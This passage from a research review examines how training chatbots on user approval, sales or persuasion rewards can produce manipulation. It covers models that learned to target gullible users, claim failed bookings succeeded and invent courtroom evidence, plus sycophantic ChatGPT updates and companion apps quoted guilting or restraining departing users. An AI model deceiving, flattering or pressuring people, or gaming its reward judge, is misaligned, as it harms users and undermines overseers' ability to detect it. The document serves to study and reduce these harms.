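| HelpSteer2 | People | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 1.41 |
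| HelpSteer3 | People | 1.24 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.13 |
| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o | 1.09 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.14 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.24 | 1.39 |

For two responses of equal length, an odds ratio of 1.24 corresponds to a preference of about 55% to 45%, the same as in the deadline example. The highest odds ratio for "rather than", 1.37, corresponds to about 58% to 42%. People rewarded the construction more than the LLM judges did. These are only correlations, and responses that use the construction may be better in other ways.

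Zamaraeva and colleagues tested the effect of wording more directly by taking 424 sentences from papers and deleting the "rather than" clause from each. They scored both versions with four public reward models. The full sentences had a higher average score on all four models, and the full version scored higher for 76% to 89% of the sentences, depending on the model.

Much of this gain came from the extra words. When the researchers replaced the contrast with a neutral clause of the same length, the score still rose by 54% to 70% of the original gain. The contrast scored higher than its neutral replacement by an average of 0.26 to 1.13 points. If these scores fit the logistic formula, that difference corresponds to a 56% to 76% probability of preferring the contrast. Each sentence had only one replacement clause, so the advantage might come mostly from the contrast's content rather than its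 form.

Two of the researchers had marked which uses annoyed them, without knowing where the sentences came from. The annoying uses tended to praise one option and disparage the other. Three of the four reward models gave extra credit to the clauses that annoyed one researcher, but there was no such pattern for the other researcher. This evidence is weak but worth following up, because downplaying the alternatives was the strategy most closely linked with success among the chatbots that sold e-books.

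None of this establishes that training spreads the construction, and one direct check found no sign that it does. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, released versions from successive stages of its training. Zamaraeva and colleagues had the eight-billion-parameter versions write papers from the same titles and abstracts. The table gives uses of "rather than" per 1,000 words in the first drafts.

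| Version of Tülu 3 | Titles from 2019 | Titles from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| After preference training | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Final model | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The drafts were short, and each version used the construction only 21 to 26 times, so the check could easily have missed a moderate rise. Tülu 3's preference data also rewarded the construction only slightly, with an odds ratio of 1.09. GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, used it about twice per 1,000 words. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that the preference data and training objectives of commercial models are the cause, but outsiders can't check this without access to the data.

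A habit may also come from a quality that developers want. UltraFeedback randomly instructed models to be helpful, honest or something else before they answered. Compared with the instruction to be helpful, the instruction to be honest raised the odds of "rather than" by 15% and of "not X but Y" by 34%, but lowered the odds of the more emphatic "not only … but" by 32%. Training a chatbot to be motivating could similarly produce more urgency than intended, though there seems to be no test of this.

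### Would raters reward pressure?

No published study appears to have tested reward models directly on false urgency, appeals to fear or grandiose stakes. The closest is an experiment in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) on replies that take over a user's judgement. An example would be a reply that settles a question of values at the user's request instead of asking what matters to them.

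Sharma and colleagues used 360 artificial prompts, chosen because models often responded to them in this way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses picked the best. This did not change the share of such replies much, though the LLM judge that labelled them was inconsistent, which could have hidden a small effect. A chatbot can also take over a decision calmly and kindly, so a reward model that neither favours nor penalises this might still favour or penalise pressure tactics such as deadlines.

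There are reasons to expect raters to penalise open pressure. Aggressive dark patterns caused a backlash among shoppers, and appeals to guilt made people less friendly when they were asked for a donation. Akbulut and colleagues found that appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. Someone who saw both replies about the data course side by side would probably choose the informative one. But participants in the DeepMind policy studies enjoyed talking to the openly manipulative chatbot as much as to the other chatbot, so raters may tolerate pressure that is less crude than "you'd be letting yourself down again".

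Training could make a marker more common even when raters don't favour it overall, if they dislike only its crude versions. Suppose again that 2% of replies contain a false deadline. Nine-tenths of these deadlines are mild, and raters choose a reply with a mild deadline over one with no deadline 55% of the time. The other tenth are blatant, and raters choose replies with those only 5% of the time. Raters are then evenly split over false deadlines as a whole, and the average reward for including one is negative. Yet after training with β = 0.1, blatant deadlines almost disappear and mild ones appear in about 12% of replies.

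This happens because a marker spreads exactly when e^(reward/β) averages higher among replies with the marker than among those without it. Shapira and colleagues show that under strong training, this average can depend mostly on a few responses with very high rewards. A developer who wants to know how raters will affect a model's use of false deadlines therefore needs to test mild and blatant ones separately.

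The paired sentences that Zamaraeva and colleagues used would suit such a test. Researchers could take helpful replies about a purchase and add a mild false deadline to one copy of each, a blatant one to another, and a neutral sentence of the same length to a third. They could then compare the scores from several reward models. A fourth copy should contain a true deadline, with the supporting facts earlier in the conversation. A reward model scores only the text it receives, so without those facts its score cannot reflect whether a deadline is true. Training might then remove useful warnings along with the false ones.

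Researchers could also search existing preference data. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that groups responses by topic and finds which concepts raters reward or penalise within each group. The method keeps only effects that have the same sign in both halves of the data, to filter out chance results. Grouping by topic would be useful here because raters ought to reward urgency in a reply about chest pain but penalise it in a reply about a course with another intake in June.

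If raters turned out to favour a marker, developers could subtract a penalty from the reward of every reply that contains it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a behaviour more common. In the original deadline example, this penalty is 0.2, which exactly cancels the advantage of including a deadline.

The penalty works only on the cases that a detector finds. Suppose the detector raises no false alarms but misses a tenth of the false deadlines, always those worded in a particular way. Training would still increase the share of replies with a false deadline from 2% to about 3%. The share of false deadlines that the detector misses would grow from a tenth to almost half, so the same detector would become less useful for monitoring the chatbot.

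## Experiments that train models on approval, sales or persuasion

Preference data can suggest what training will do to a marker, but training a model and comparing its messages before and after is more direct. Researchers have done this with several rewards that depend on the listener's reaction. An early demonstration, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), rewarded a chatbot for users' approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) rewarded models for winning sales, votes and likes. The most detailed experiment, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), rewarded a model playing a prosecutor for changing a juror's mind. In all three, language models played the audience.

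| Study | Models trained | Reward | Simulated audience | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Gemma 2 | The user's rating of the conversation | Llama 3 8B or GPT-4o mini | Encouraging harm, lying about bookings, steering users, extreme agreement |
| El and Zou | Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B | The audience choosing the message over another | GPT-4o mini playing 20 characters | Misrepresentation, populist language, invented numbers, unsafe encouragement |
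| Wei and colleagues | Qwen3 4B and 8B | The rise in the juror's belief that the defendant is guilty | Qwen3.5 35B | 11 misaligned strategies and the number of invented facts |

None of the three reports whether training made false urgency more common. They mostly counted deception, with a few markers of pressure.

### Approval from vulnerable users

Williams and colleagues had a language model read each conversation from the user's point of view and rate the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. They treated the top sixteenth of conversations as if the user had clicked thumbs-up, and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training then made the chatbot more likely to write replies like those in the top group, and the cycle began again with new conversations. They tried this in four settings:

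- In therapy-style chats, users wanted to do something harmful, such as drink or gamble, and gave high ratings to encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In booking chats, the booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather.
- In advice chats, users were unsure about trying something risky, and those who tried it had a good time and gave better ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.
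- In political chats, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

The original model had already been through safety training and rarely did most of these things, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Little of it would look like high pressure in a transcript, because the chatbot mostly told people what they wanted to hear or didn't mention the drawbacks.

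Few real people would approve of a therapist who encouraged them to steal, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users giving high ratings to harmful encouragement. The chatbot received notes about each user, and the notes on the 2% suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. It learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice.

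The chatbot could also identify vulnerable users when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In one version, half the users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their only other difference from the rest was that they preferred red to blue. The chatbot learned to use this preference to tell the groups apart. In another version, nothing in the opening message distinguished the two groups, so the chatbot had to work out from the conversation which group each user belonged to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with the vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

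This kind of targeting makes harmful replies easy to miss when auditing a chatbot, which is a serious problem. If only 2% of conversations contain harmful replies, an auditor who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing none. An auditor whose simulated users are all sensible might never see one.

Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language did not reliably detect the manipulation that Williams and colleagues' models learned in training. Even models trained entirely on vulnerable users often scored about the same as before training, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ. A judge given conversations like those used in training could detect the blatant encouragement in the therapy chats, but it was much worse at detecting subtle steering.

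The obvious remedies also had disappointing results. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to stop the harmful encouragement. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking chats, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk people out of booking instead.

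### Sales, votes and likes

El and Zou gave their models 1,024 descriptions of electronic products and asked for sales pitches that stayed true to them. The models also wrote campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts based on news articles. Twenty simulated people then chose between two versions of each message. The simulated people were not representative of typical shoppers, as their biographies included those of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

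One training method taught the model to write more like the version that most of the audience chose. Another, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the reasons audience members gave for their choices. El and Zou summarise the sales result as a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, though both figures need some explanation.

The 6.3% means the audience chose the trained model's pitch over the untrained model's in 56.3% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. The 14.0% is a relative rise, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. The two figures also come from different training methods. One method gained 6.3 points and raised deception by 5.7%, and the other gained 5.9 points and raised deception by 14.0%. The summary of the election results similarly combines figures from two models.

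The next table shows the share of messages that the judge flagged before and after training with text feedback. The last two columns show the relative change, averaged over both models and both training methods. The second audience consisted of people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city.

| Behaviour | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Average change, first audience | Average change, second audience |
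|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% | +29% | +18% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% | +10% | +19% |
| Invented numbers in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | +25% | 0% |
| Invented numbers in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% | +71% | +9% |
| Unsafe encouragement in social media posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% | +22% | −6% |

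El and Zou call the invented numbers "disinformation". They used GPT-4o to check whether a message contained any quantity that wasn't in the source. This test would count a correct number taken from elsewhere and miss a false claim that had no number in it. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths and the trained model wrote 80.

The question about misrepresentation is whether a pitch recommends, justifies or minimises unfair or deceptive conduct, which is not quite the same as whether the pitch itself is deceptive. El and Zou's example is still a clear enough case of misrepresentation. The trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

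Changes this small are hard to measure with an LLM judge. When GPT-4o judged the untrained Llama model's pitches three times, the share it flagged ranged from 1.8% to 2.5%, a larger difference than the effect of training. El and Zou also compared the judge with human labels on 20 examples per question, but only 10 of these were negative, far too few to detect a false alarm rate of 1% or 2%. A rate that low would be enough to account for most of the misrepresentation the judge flagged.

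The evidence on populist language is stronger. The judge found that charged phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken" became more common with both models, both training methods and both audiences. In one example, the model described a candidate as a "defender of our Constitution" before training and as an opponent of "the radical progressive left's assault" on it afterward. This language is close to the us-and-them marker, and the model learned it because the simulated voters preferred it.

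El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on people. They showed 38 paid survey participants pairs of pitches for 49 products and asked which pitch would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost exactly the simulated result. Each person answered about 25 questions, but the statistical test treated every answer as independent, so the result is less certain than it appears.

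Misrepresentation can explain very little of that advantage. If 2.6% of the trained model's pitches were deceptive and every one of them won, they would add only 1.3 points to a win rate of 50%. The rest must come from something the judge didn't check for. It could be clearer writing, or urgency and exaggerated praise.

### A prosecutor rewarded for belief

Product descriptions are short, so it can be hard to tell whether a claim is invented or general knowledge. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by using 1,221 criminal trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Each trial comes with a numbered list of evidence. One language model plays the prosecutor and another plays the juror, but only the prosecutor sees the list. The prosecutor makes three arguments, and after each one the juror states the probability that the defendant is guilty.

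The reward for a whole game is

reward = final belief − initial belief + 0.1 × format score

where the format score only checks that the prosecutor lays out its answer correctly. A neutral juror starts at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1. Wei and colleagues trained on 1,121 of the trials and tested on the other 100.

With the stubborn juror, training increased the average rise in belief that the defendant was guilty from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. The highest possible rise is 0.9, so by the end of training the prosecutor was convincing this juror that nearly every defendant was guilty.

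An LLM judge checked each game for 11 strategies that Wei and colleagues class as misaligned. Four distort the facts: false information, misrepresentation of real evidence, false promises and rumours. The other seven, which they call coercive, are belief coercion, social punishment, authority impersonation, creating dependency, procedural manipulation, discouragement and threats. After training, the average number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%. The number of invented facts more than quadrupled, from about one per game to more than six with the stubborn juror.

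One trial concerned the theft of a sailor's bag of clothes. In its second argument, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from the pub, timed at 8:17 p.m. Neither was in the evidence, and the trial took place in 1913 or earlier, before pubs had video cameras.

The juror's instructions help to explain why this worked. According to them, the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but whatever it revealed was "always true". A juror who follows that instruction has no reason to doubt the video. A person would probably laugh at the video, but might accept an invented detail that sounded more plausible.

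The prosecutor also invented more when the juror was harder to convince. After training, false information appeared in 73% of games with the neutral juror and nearly all games with the stubborn one. The models also invented information in tasks they hadn't trained on, in which a seller persuades someone to view a house and a nutritionist advises a patient. A model that learns to invent evidence in court may therefore also invent facts when selling.

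Belief coercion was also among the strategies that grew most. It means telling the juror what to believe, as in "I urge you to update your belief" or a statement that the probability of guilt is now over 90%. This puts more pressure on the juror than an argument from evidence, but it is much milder than the threats that philosophers call coercion, and real prosecutors routinely urge juries to convict.

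The list of misaligned strategies leaves out much of high-pressure persuasion. Wei and colleagues classed 31 of the 42 strategies in the scheme they used as aligned, including time pressure, scarcity, asking for a small commitment before a larger one, and appeals to guilt or fear. A prosecutor could therefore have learned to hurry the juror in every game without adding to the 25% increase.

### Which strategies earned more

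Wei and colleagues checked 8,800 games against the stubborn juror for all 42 strategies to find out what the reward favoured. Simply comparing games with and without a strategy would be misleading, because some trials have much stronger evidence than others.

Suppose that inventing evidence always raises the juror's final belief by 0.10, from 0.80 to 0.90 in a strong case and from 0.40 to 0.50 in a weak one. Suppose also that the prosecutor invents evidence in 20 of 100 games on the strong case and 80 of 100 on the weak one. The average final belief is then 0.58 in games with invented evidence and 0.72 in the rest, so inventing evidence seems to lower the juror's belief.

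The researchers corrected for this by removing the average effect of each trial, and of each combination of model and instructions, from both the juror's final belief and the record of whether each strategy appeared. They then correlated the remainders to see whether belief tended to be higher than usual for that trial and set-up when a strategy appeared.

Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the strongest positive correlations with higher belief, and training increased these three strategies most. But logical argument also correlated with higher belief, as did anchoring, which means giving a first figure or fact that shapes later judgements. The reward didn't distinguish honest strategies from dishonest ones, so training could strengthen whichever were easiest to find.

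These correlations don't prove that a strategy changed the juror's mind. In one forgery trial, the juror's belief had already reached 0.92 when the prosecutor announced that the probability of guilt was "98% or higher". If prosecutors make such statements when they are already winning, belief coercion would show a positive correlation even if the statements had no effect.

Wei and colleagues also asked whether the models knew they were inventing things. They collected invented claims and asked the models that had written them whether each was true of the case. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising the same claims as false, and they did worse when asked during the trial than outside it. Some of the fabrication was therefore probably error rather than deliberate deception, though either would mislead a juror.

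### Penalties and clean examples

Wei and colleagues compared several remedies. The simplest was to list the permitted and forbidden strategies in the prosecutor's instructions. Before training, this reduced the number of misaligned strategies by 6% for the 4B model and 14% for the 8B model. They also taught the models from 614 games in which the judge had found no misaligned strategies. The effects of both remedies weakened once the models trained for belief alone.

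In one game, a model with the full list of rules wrote that it would make no false claims. It then presented a threatening letter dated 1 November 1849 that didn't exist.

The researchers got better results with a penalty, subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy the judge found. A stubborn juror's belief can rise by at most 0.9, so three such strategies cancelled the largest possible gain.

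The best results came from combining the list of rules, clean examples written by GPT-5.4 mini, and the penalty. The table shows the change after 200 training steps.

| Remedy | Misaligned strategies, 4B | Misaligned strategies, 8B | Rise in juror's belief, 4B | Rise in juror's belief, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and penalty | −57% | −55% | +27% | +26% |
| Rules, penalty and GPT-5.4 mini's examples | −72% | −61% | +31% | +49% |

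Models trained with this combination balanced persuasion and honesty similarly to GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5. The prosecutor was less persuasive than after unrestricted training, which had increased the rise in the juror's belief by 76% for the 4B model and 132% for the 8B model. But in the trial over the stolen bag, a prosecutor trained with all three remedies still raised the juror's belief from 0.10 to 0.82 in two arguments, without using the confession or the video. It relied on where the police had found the clothes and on the defendants' false denials.

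The penalty reduced coercive strategies more than distortions of fact. One possible reason is that it counted each strategy only once, so inventing six facts drew the same penalty as inventing one. Penalising every invented fact might work better. After training to recognise fabrications, the models did so almost perfectly, but they argued much as before.

People checked the judge's labels on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.81), but they saw the judge's answers first, which usually increases agreement. The 30 games also came from untrained models and models trained with the penalty, so nobody checked the judge's labels for the unrestricted models that produced the main result.

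The same judge set the penalty and measured whether it worked, so some of the apparent improvement may come from models learning to write things that this judge doesn't flag, as happened with the filter in the booking chats. A fairer test would use a different judge, or people, to score the final models.

### When real people give the feedback

The clearest case in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model's responses were aimed at pleasing users, through flattery but also by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". Urging impulsive actions is close to false urgency, although the impulse was usually the user's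 own.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. It called this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that separated the causes. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

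OpenAI's tests failed in much the same way as the benchmarks Williams and colleagues used. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. Users' approval had helped to shape the model, so it was a poor test of whether the model had become sycophantic.

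Meta has published a more controlled test on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart emoji, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts, and randomly assigned users to one of them. Compared with the version that gave hearts no weight, the version with a small weight received 9.7% more hearts and the version with a larger weight received 28% more.

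The chatbot became more cheerful, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Strong training on hearts could also produce repeated endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often used the heart to end a conversation warmly. The chatbot earned approval without becoming more useful, though not through high-pressure persuasion. Han and colleagues also noticed that the reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom send a heart after a refusal.

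The best evidence on persuasion itself from real people comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' British study of political conversations. They used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far each reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale and added about one checkable claim to each conversation. Leading commercial models became about 0.6 points more persuasive. Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose, which is consistent with what happened in the simulated courtroom.

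The use of simulated audiences is a good reason to doubt the exact figures, but not the general finding that rewarding a reaction can encourage dishonest ways of getting it. The simulations are least reliable where a real person could check a claim or refuse to believe it. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrications. Williams and colleagues plausibly argue that their result needs only a few users to reward harmful replies, but their simulation can't show how many such users there are or how easily a chatbot would find them.

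A stronger objection is that these rewards differ from those of ordinary RLHF. A chatbot normally has no information about the paid raters who judge it, so it can't target the gullible ones as models did in the therapy chats. But it can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Jiaxin Wen and others in which RLHF taught models to mislead human evaluators about whether the models' answers were correct.

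Training a sales chatbot on completed purchases would be much closer to these experiments than to ordinary RLHF. A company that did this could also fill the main gap in the experiments with little extra work. It could randomly assign customers to different versions of the chatbot, as Meta did, and count the false deadlines and appeals to guilt in each version's messages to see whether training on sales had made them more common.

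## What has been found in real conversations with chatbots

Experiments on small models show what training on approval or sales can produce. Researchers have studied chatbots already on the market by testing apps themselves, collecting logs from users, and using language models to analyze a company's own records. The rates they report depend heavily on how they chose the conversations, since logs collected only from people who came to harm will contain far more problems than a random sample.

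### Saying goodbye to a companion app

A companion app offers a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. Many of these apps earn more from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases when people use them for longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what six popular apps do when a user tries to leave.

People sometimes say goodbye to chatbots. A search of three sets of real conversations for 60 farewell phrases found at least one in 23% of conversations on Cleverbot, an old general-purpose chatbot, about 12% of those on Flourish, a wellness app, and about 12% of those in an earlier study of loneliness. People were more likely to say goodbye in longer conversations.

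In the test of the six apps, GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then sent a ready-made goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers ran 200 separate conversations on each app, and two of the researchers labelled the replies. The paper's abstract calls these "1,200 real farewells". The apps and their replies were real, but no real users took part.

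The researchers classed 59% of replies as manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai, 13.5% on Chai and none on Flourish. The paper's average of 37.4% excludes Flourish. Including it would lower the average to 31%.

The 374 manipulative replies used six tactics, and some replies used more than one:

- Premature exit (128 replies) suggests that the user is going too soon, as in "You're leaving already?"
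- Emotional neglect (79) suggests that leaving will hurt the chatbot: "I exist solely for you, remember?"
- Pressure to respond (74) demands an answer: "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?"
- Fear of missing out (58) holds out a reason to stay, such as a selfie the user hasn't seen.
- Restraint (50) uses words as if the user needed permission to go: "No, you're not going."
- Ignoring the goodbye (12) means carrying on as if the user had not sent it.

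The most common tactic is also the mildest, since friends often say things like "You're leaving already?" without being manipulative. Even if that tactic isn't counted, about a quarter of the replies on the five apps were manipulative. Some of the restraint may have been role-play, because the researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and some users may want a possessive character, although the simulated user hadn't asked for one.

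These rates apply only to replies to a goodbye, and most conversations don't contain a goodbye. If people said goodbye on the five apps about as often as in the three sets of real conversations, between 4% and 9% of conversations would include a manipulative reply. Someone who has long conversations and usually says goodbye would see such replies more often.

### Whether the tactics keep people there

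De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the tactics on people. They recruited 1,161 people online and had them chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie, then send a goodbye. Each person received a randomly chosen reply and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an invented app that ended with one of these replies, and rated how much they would want to stop using the app.

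| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

All five tactics kept people chatting significantly longer than the neutral reply did. The most effective one kept them chatting for about 80 extra seconds. The paper's headline claim that manipulative goodbyes increase engagement "by up to 14×" sounds more dramatic than that because most people who got the neutral reply left almost at once.

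That tactic was fear of missing out, phrased as "before you go, I want to say one more thing." The message withholds something, so the natural response is to ask what it is. In a sample the researchers read of conversations where people had stayed, everyone who received this message expressed curiosity. It worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of chat, so it doesn't seem to depend on a relationship with the chatbot.

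Much of the extra chatting consisted of people trying to leave. In the sample, which covered all five tactics, 75% said again that they were going and 43% answered politely. Some reassured the chatbot or offered to come back later. Others were annoyed, and one answered a restraint message with "Are you threatening me?" A company that measured only minutes and messages would count all of this as engagement.

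People also rated how angry, curious, guilty or amused they felt. Angrier people sent more messages but did not stay longer, which fits short, irritated replies. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effect. People gave these ratings after the conversation ended, so a long argument with Jessie could have caused some of the anger.

The experiment provides better evidence on guilt than the donation conversations because it assigned the guilt-inducing message at random. That message, labeled "emotional neglect" in the table, had the smallest effect on staying and one of the largest on wanting to quit. Guilt might work better on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

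People rated the fear-of-missing-out and premature-exit tactics as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but neither tactic significantly increased their wish to stop using the app. A company could therefore use them without seeing many complaints, as with the mild version of Luguri and Strahilevitz's sign-up page.

The cause of these replies is unknown, but De Freitas and colleagues suggest it could be training for engagement, instructions from developers, or a side effect of fine-tuning. The result for Flourish, a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion app can let users end a conversation without pressuring them to stay.

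### Logs from people who reported harm

An audit with four exchanges can't show what happens over months. Researchers need long logs for that, and people seldom share them unless something has gone wrong. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. The users or their families provided the logs. Some participants answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group. Journalists had already written about several of them. Where the logs identified the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

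Some of these cases are serious. One user believed they had invented a way to travel faster than light, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein. Another showed the chatbot articles that contradicted its claims to be sentient. It dismissed the articles and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something powerful people wanted to suppress. A third died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

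The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 53 labels, or codes, which they reduced to 28. These fall into five groups: sycophancy, romantic or friendly attachment, delusional content, mental health, and harm to oneself or others. Some codes apply to the user's messages and some to the chatbot's. The code closest to grandiose stakes is "grand significance", which applies when the chatbot gives the user or the conversation grand, historical or cosmic importance. In one example, the chatbot described a user's idea as "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP".

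Gemini 3 Flash, an LLM judge, read every message with the three before it and scored the message from 0 to 10 on each relevant code. The threshold for a match was 7 for most codes and 9 for the rest. To check the judge, the researchers drew 20 messages for each code, ten that it had flagged and ten at random, and had three people label each one. The judge's agreement with the human majority was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.566. Agreement among the people was only slightly higher, at 0.613 on a similar measure.

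The codes vary widely around these averages. The table shows each code's rate in chatbot messages, averaged across the 19 participants, and how often the human majority confirmed the judge's flags in the check.

| Code | Share of chatbot messages | Flags that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Positive affirmation | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Summary of what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
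| Claiming or implying sentience | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Claiming a unique connection with the user | 7.7% | 7 of 11 |
| Saying that others admire the user | 3.6% | 0 of 2 |

The 37.5% for grand significance is therefore probably too high. If people would confirm 4 in 13 flags across all the logs, the true figure would be about 12%. Thirteen messages are too few for a precise estimate, and a plausible range is about 3% to 23%. The human labels for this code are also not very reliable. Kappa among the three readers was 0.167, and they never all agreed that a message showed grand significance.

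The judge's figure for claims of sentience is much more dependable than its figure for grandiose stakes. Readers can recognise a sentience claim such as "I believe in you, with every ounce of my soul" more consistently than they can decide when praise becomes grandiose. A useful detector of grandiose stakes would need a narrower definition, perhaps limited to claims that an idea will change history or make a fortune.

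Moore and colleagues also checked which codes went with longer conversations. For each code, they used whether a message had the code and how far through the conversation it came to predict how many messages remained. After a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after a message without it. The code for grand significance also had one of the strongest links with length. This doesn't show that flattery kept people talking, because someone already absorbed in a theory of the universe will probably write more messages and receive more praise for it.

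The chatbot sometimes followed the user's lead. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages. A recruiter usually starts with a goal and persuades the target to accept it, but in many of these logs the user and the chatbot seem to have built up the belief together.

The rates in these logs can't be applied to ordinary use. The participants had come forward because of harm, and the researchers excluded logs without evidence of delusions, so delusional conversations were bound to be common. The study also had no comparison group of similar users who came to no harm. Since chatbots often praise people, nobody can tell whether the 19 participants received more praise than other users. One participant contributed 31% of all the messages, but averaging across participants keeps that person from dominating the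 rates.

### A random sample of ordinary use

*Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic study, includes a survey of 1.5 million randomly sampled conversations that people had with Claude on its consumer website and apps between 12 and 19 December 2025.

The researchers used Clio, a tool for analysing conversations without having staff read them. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated three risks in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe: that the user would come to false beliefs, hand over moral judgements to the chatbot, or hand over personal decisions and actions to it. It also wrote a description of each relevant conversation. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group with illustrative phrases that were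 not verbatim quotations.

The most common severe risk was distorted beliefs, a category that covers replies that confirm a delusion or supply invented information. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds of severe risk were rarer but still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. These ratings describe what a conversation could lead to. In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having actually adopted a false belief, such as acting on it.

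The risk depended strongly on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Software made up around 40% of use, which helps keep the overall rate low.

The summaries of severe cases contain some familiar markers of high-pressure persuasion. In one group, Claude answered users' claims of being a prophet or a divine being with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "THIS IS REAL". In another, it treated ordinary coincidences as proof that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting the user. Elsewhere it called users' partners toxic or narcissistic and told users to leave or block them. That could isolate someone or be good advice about an abusive partner, and a summary can't show which.

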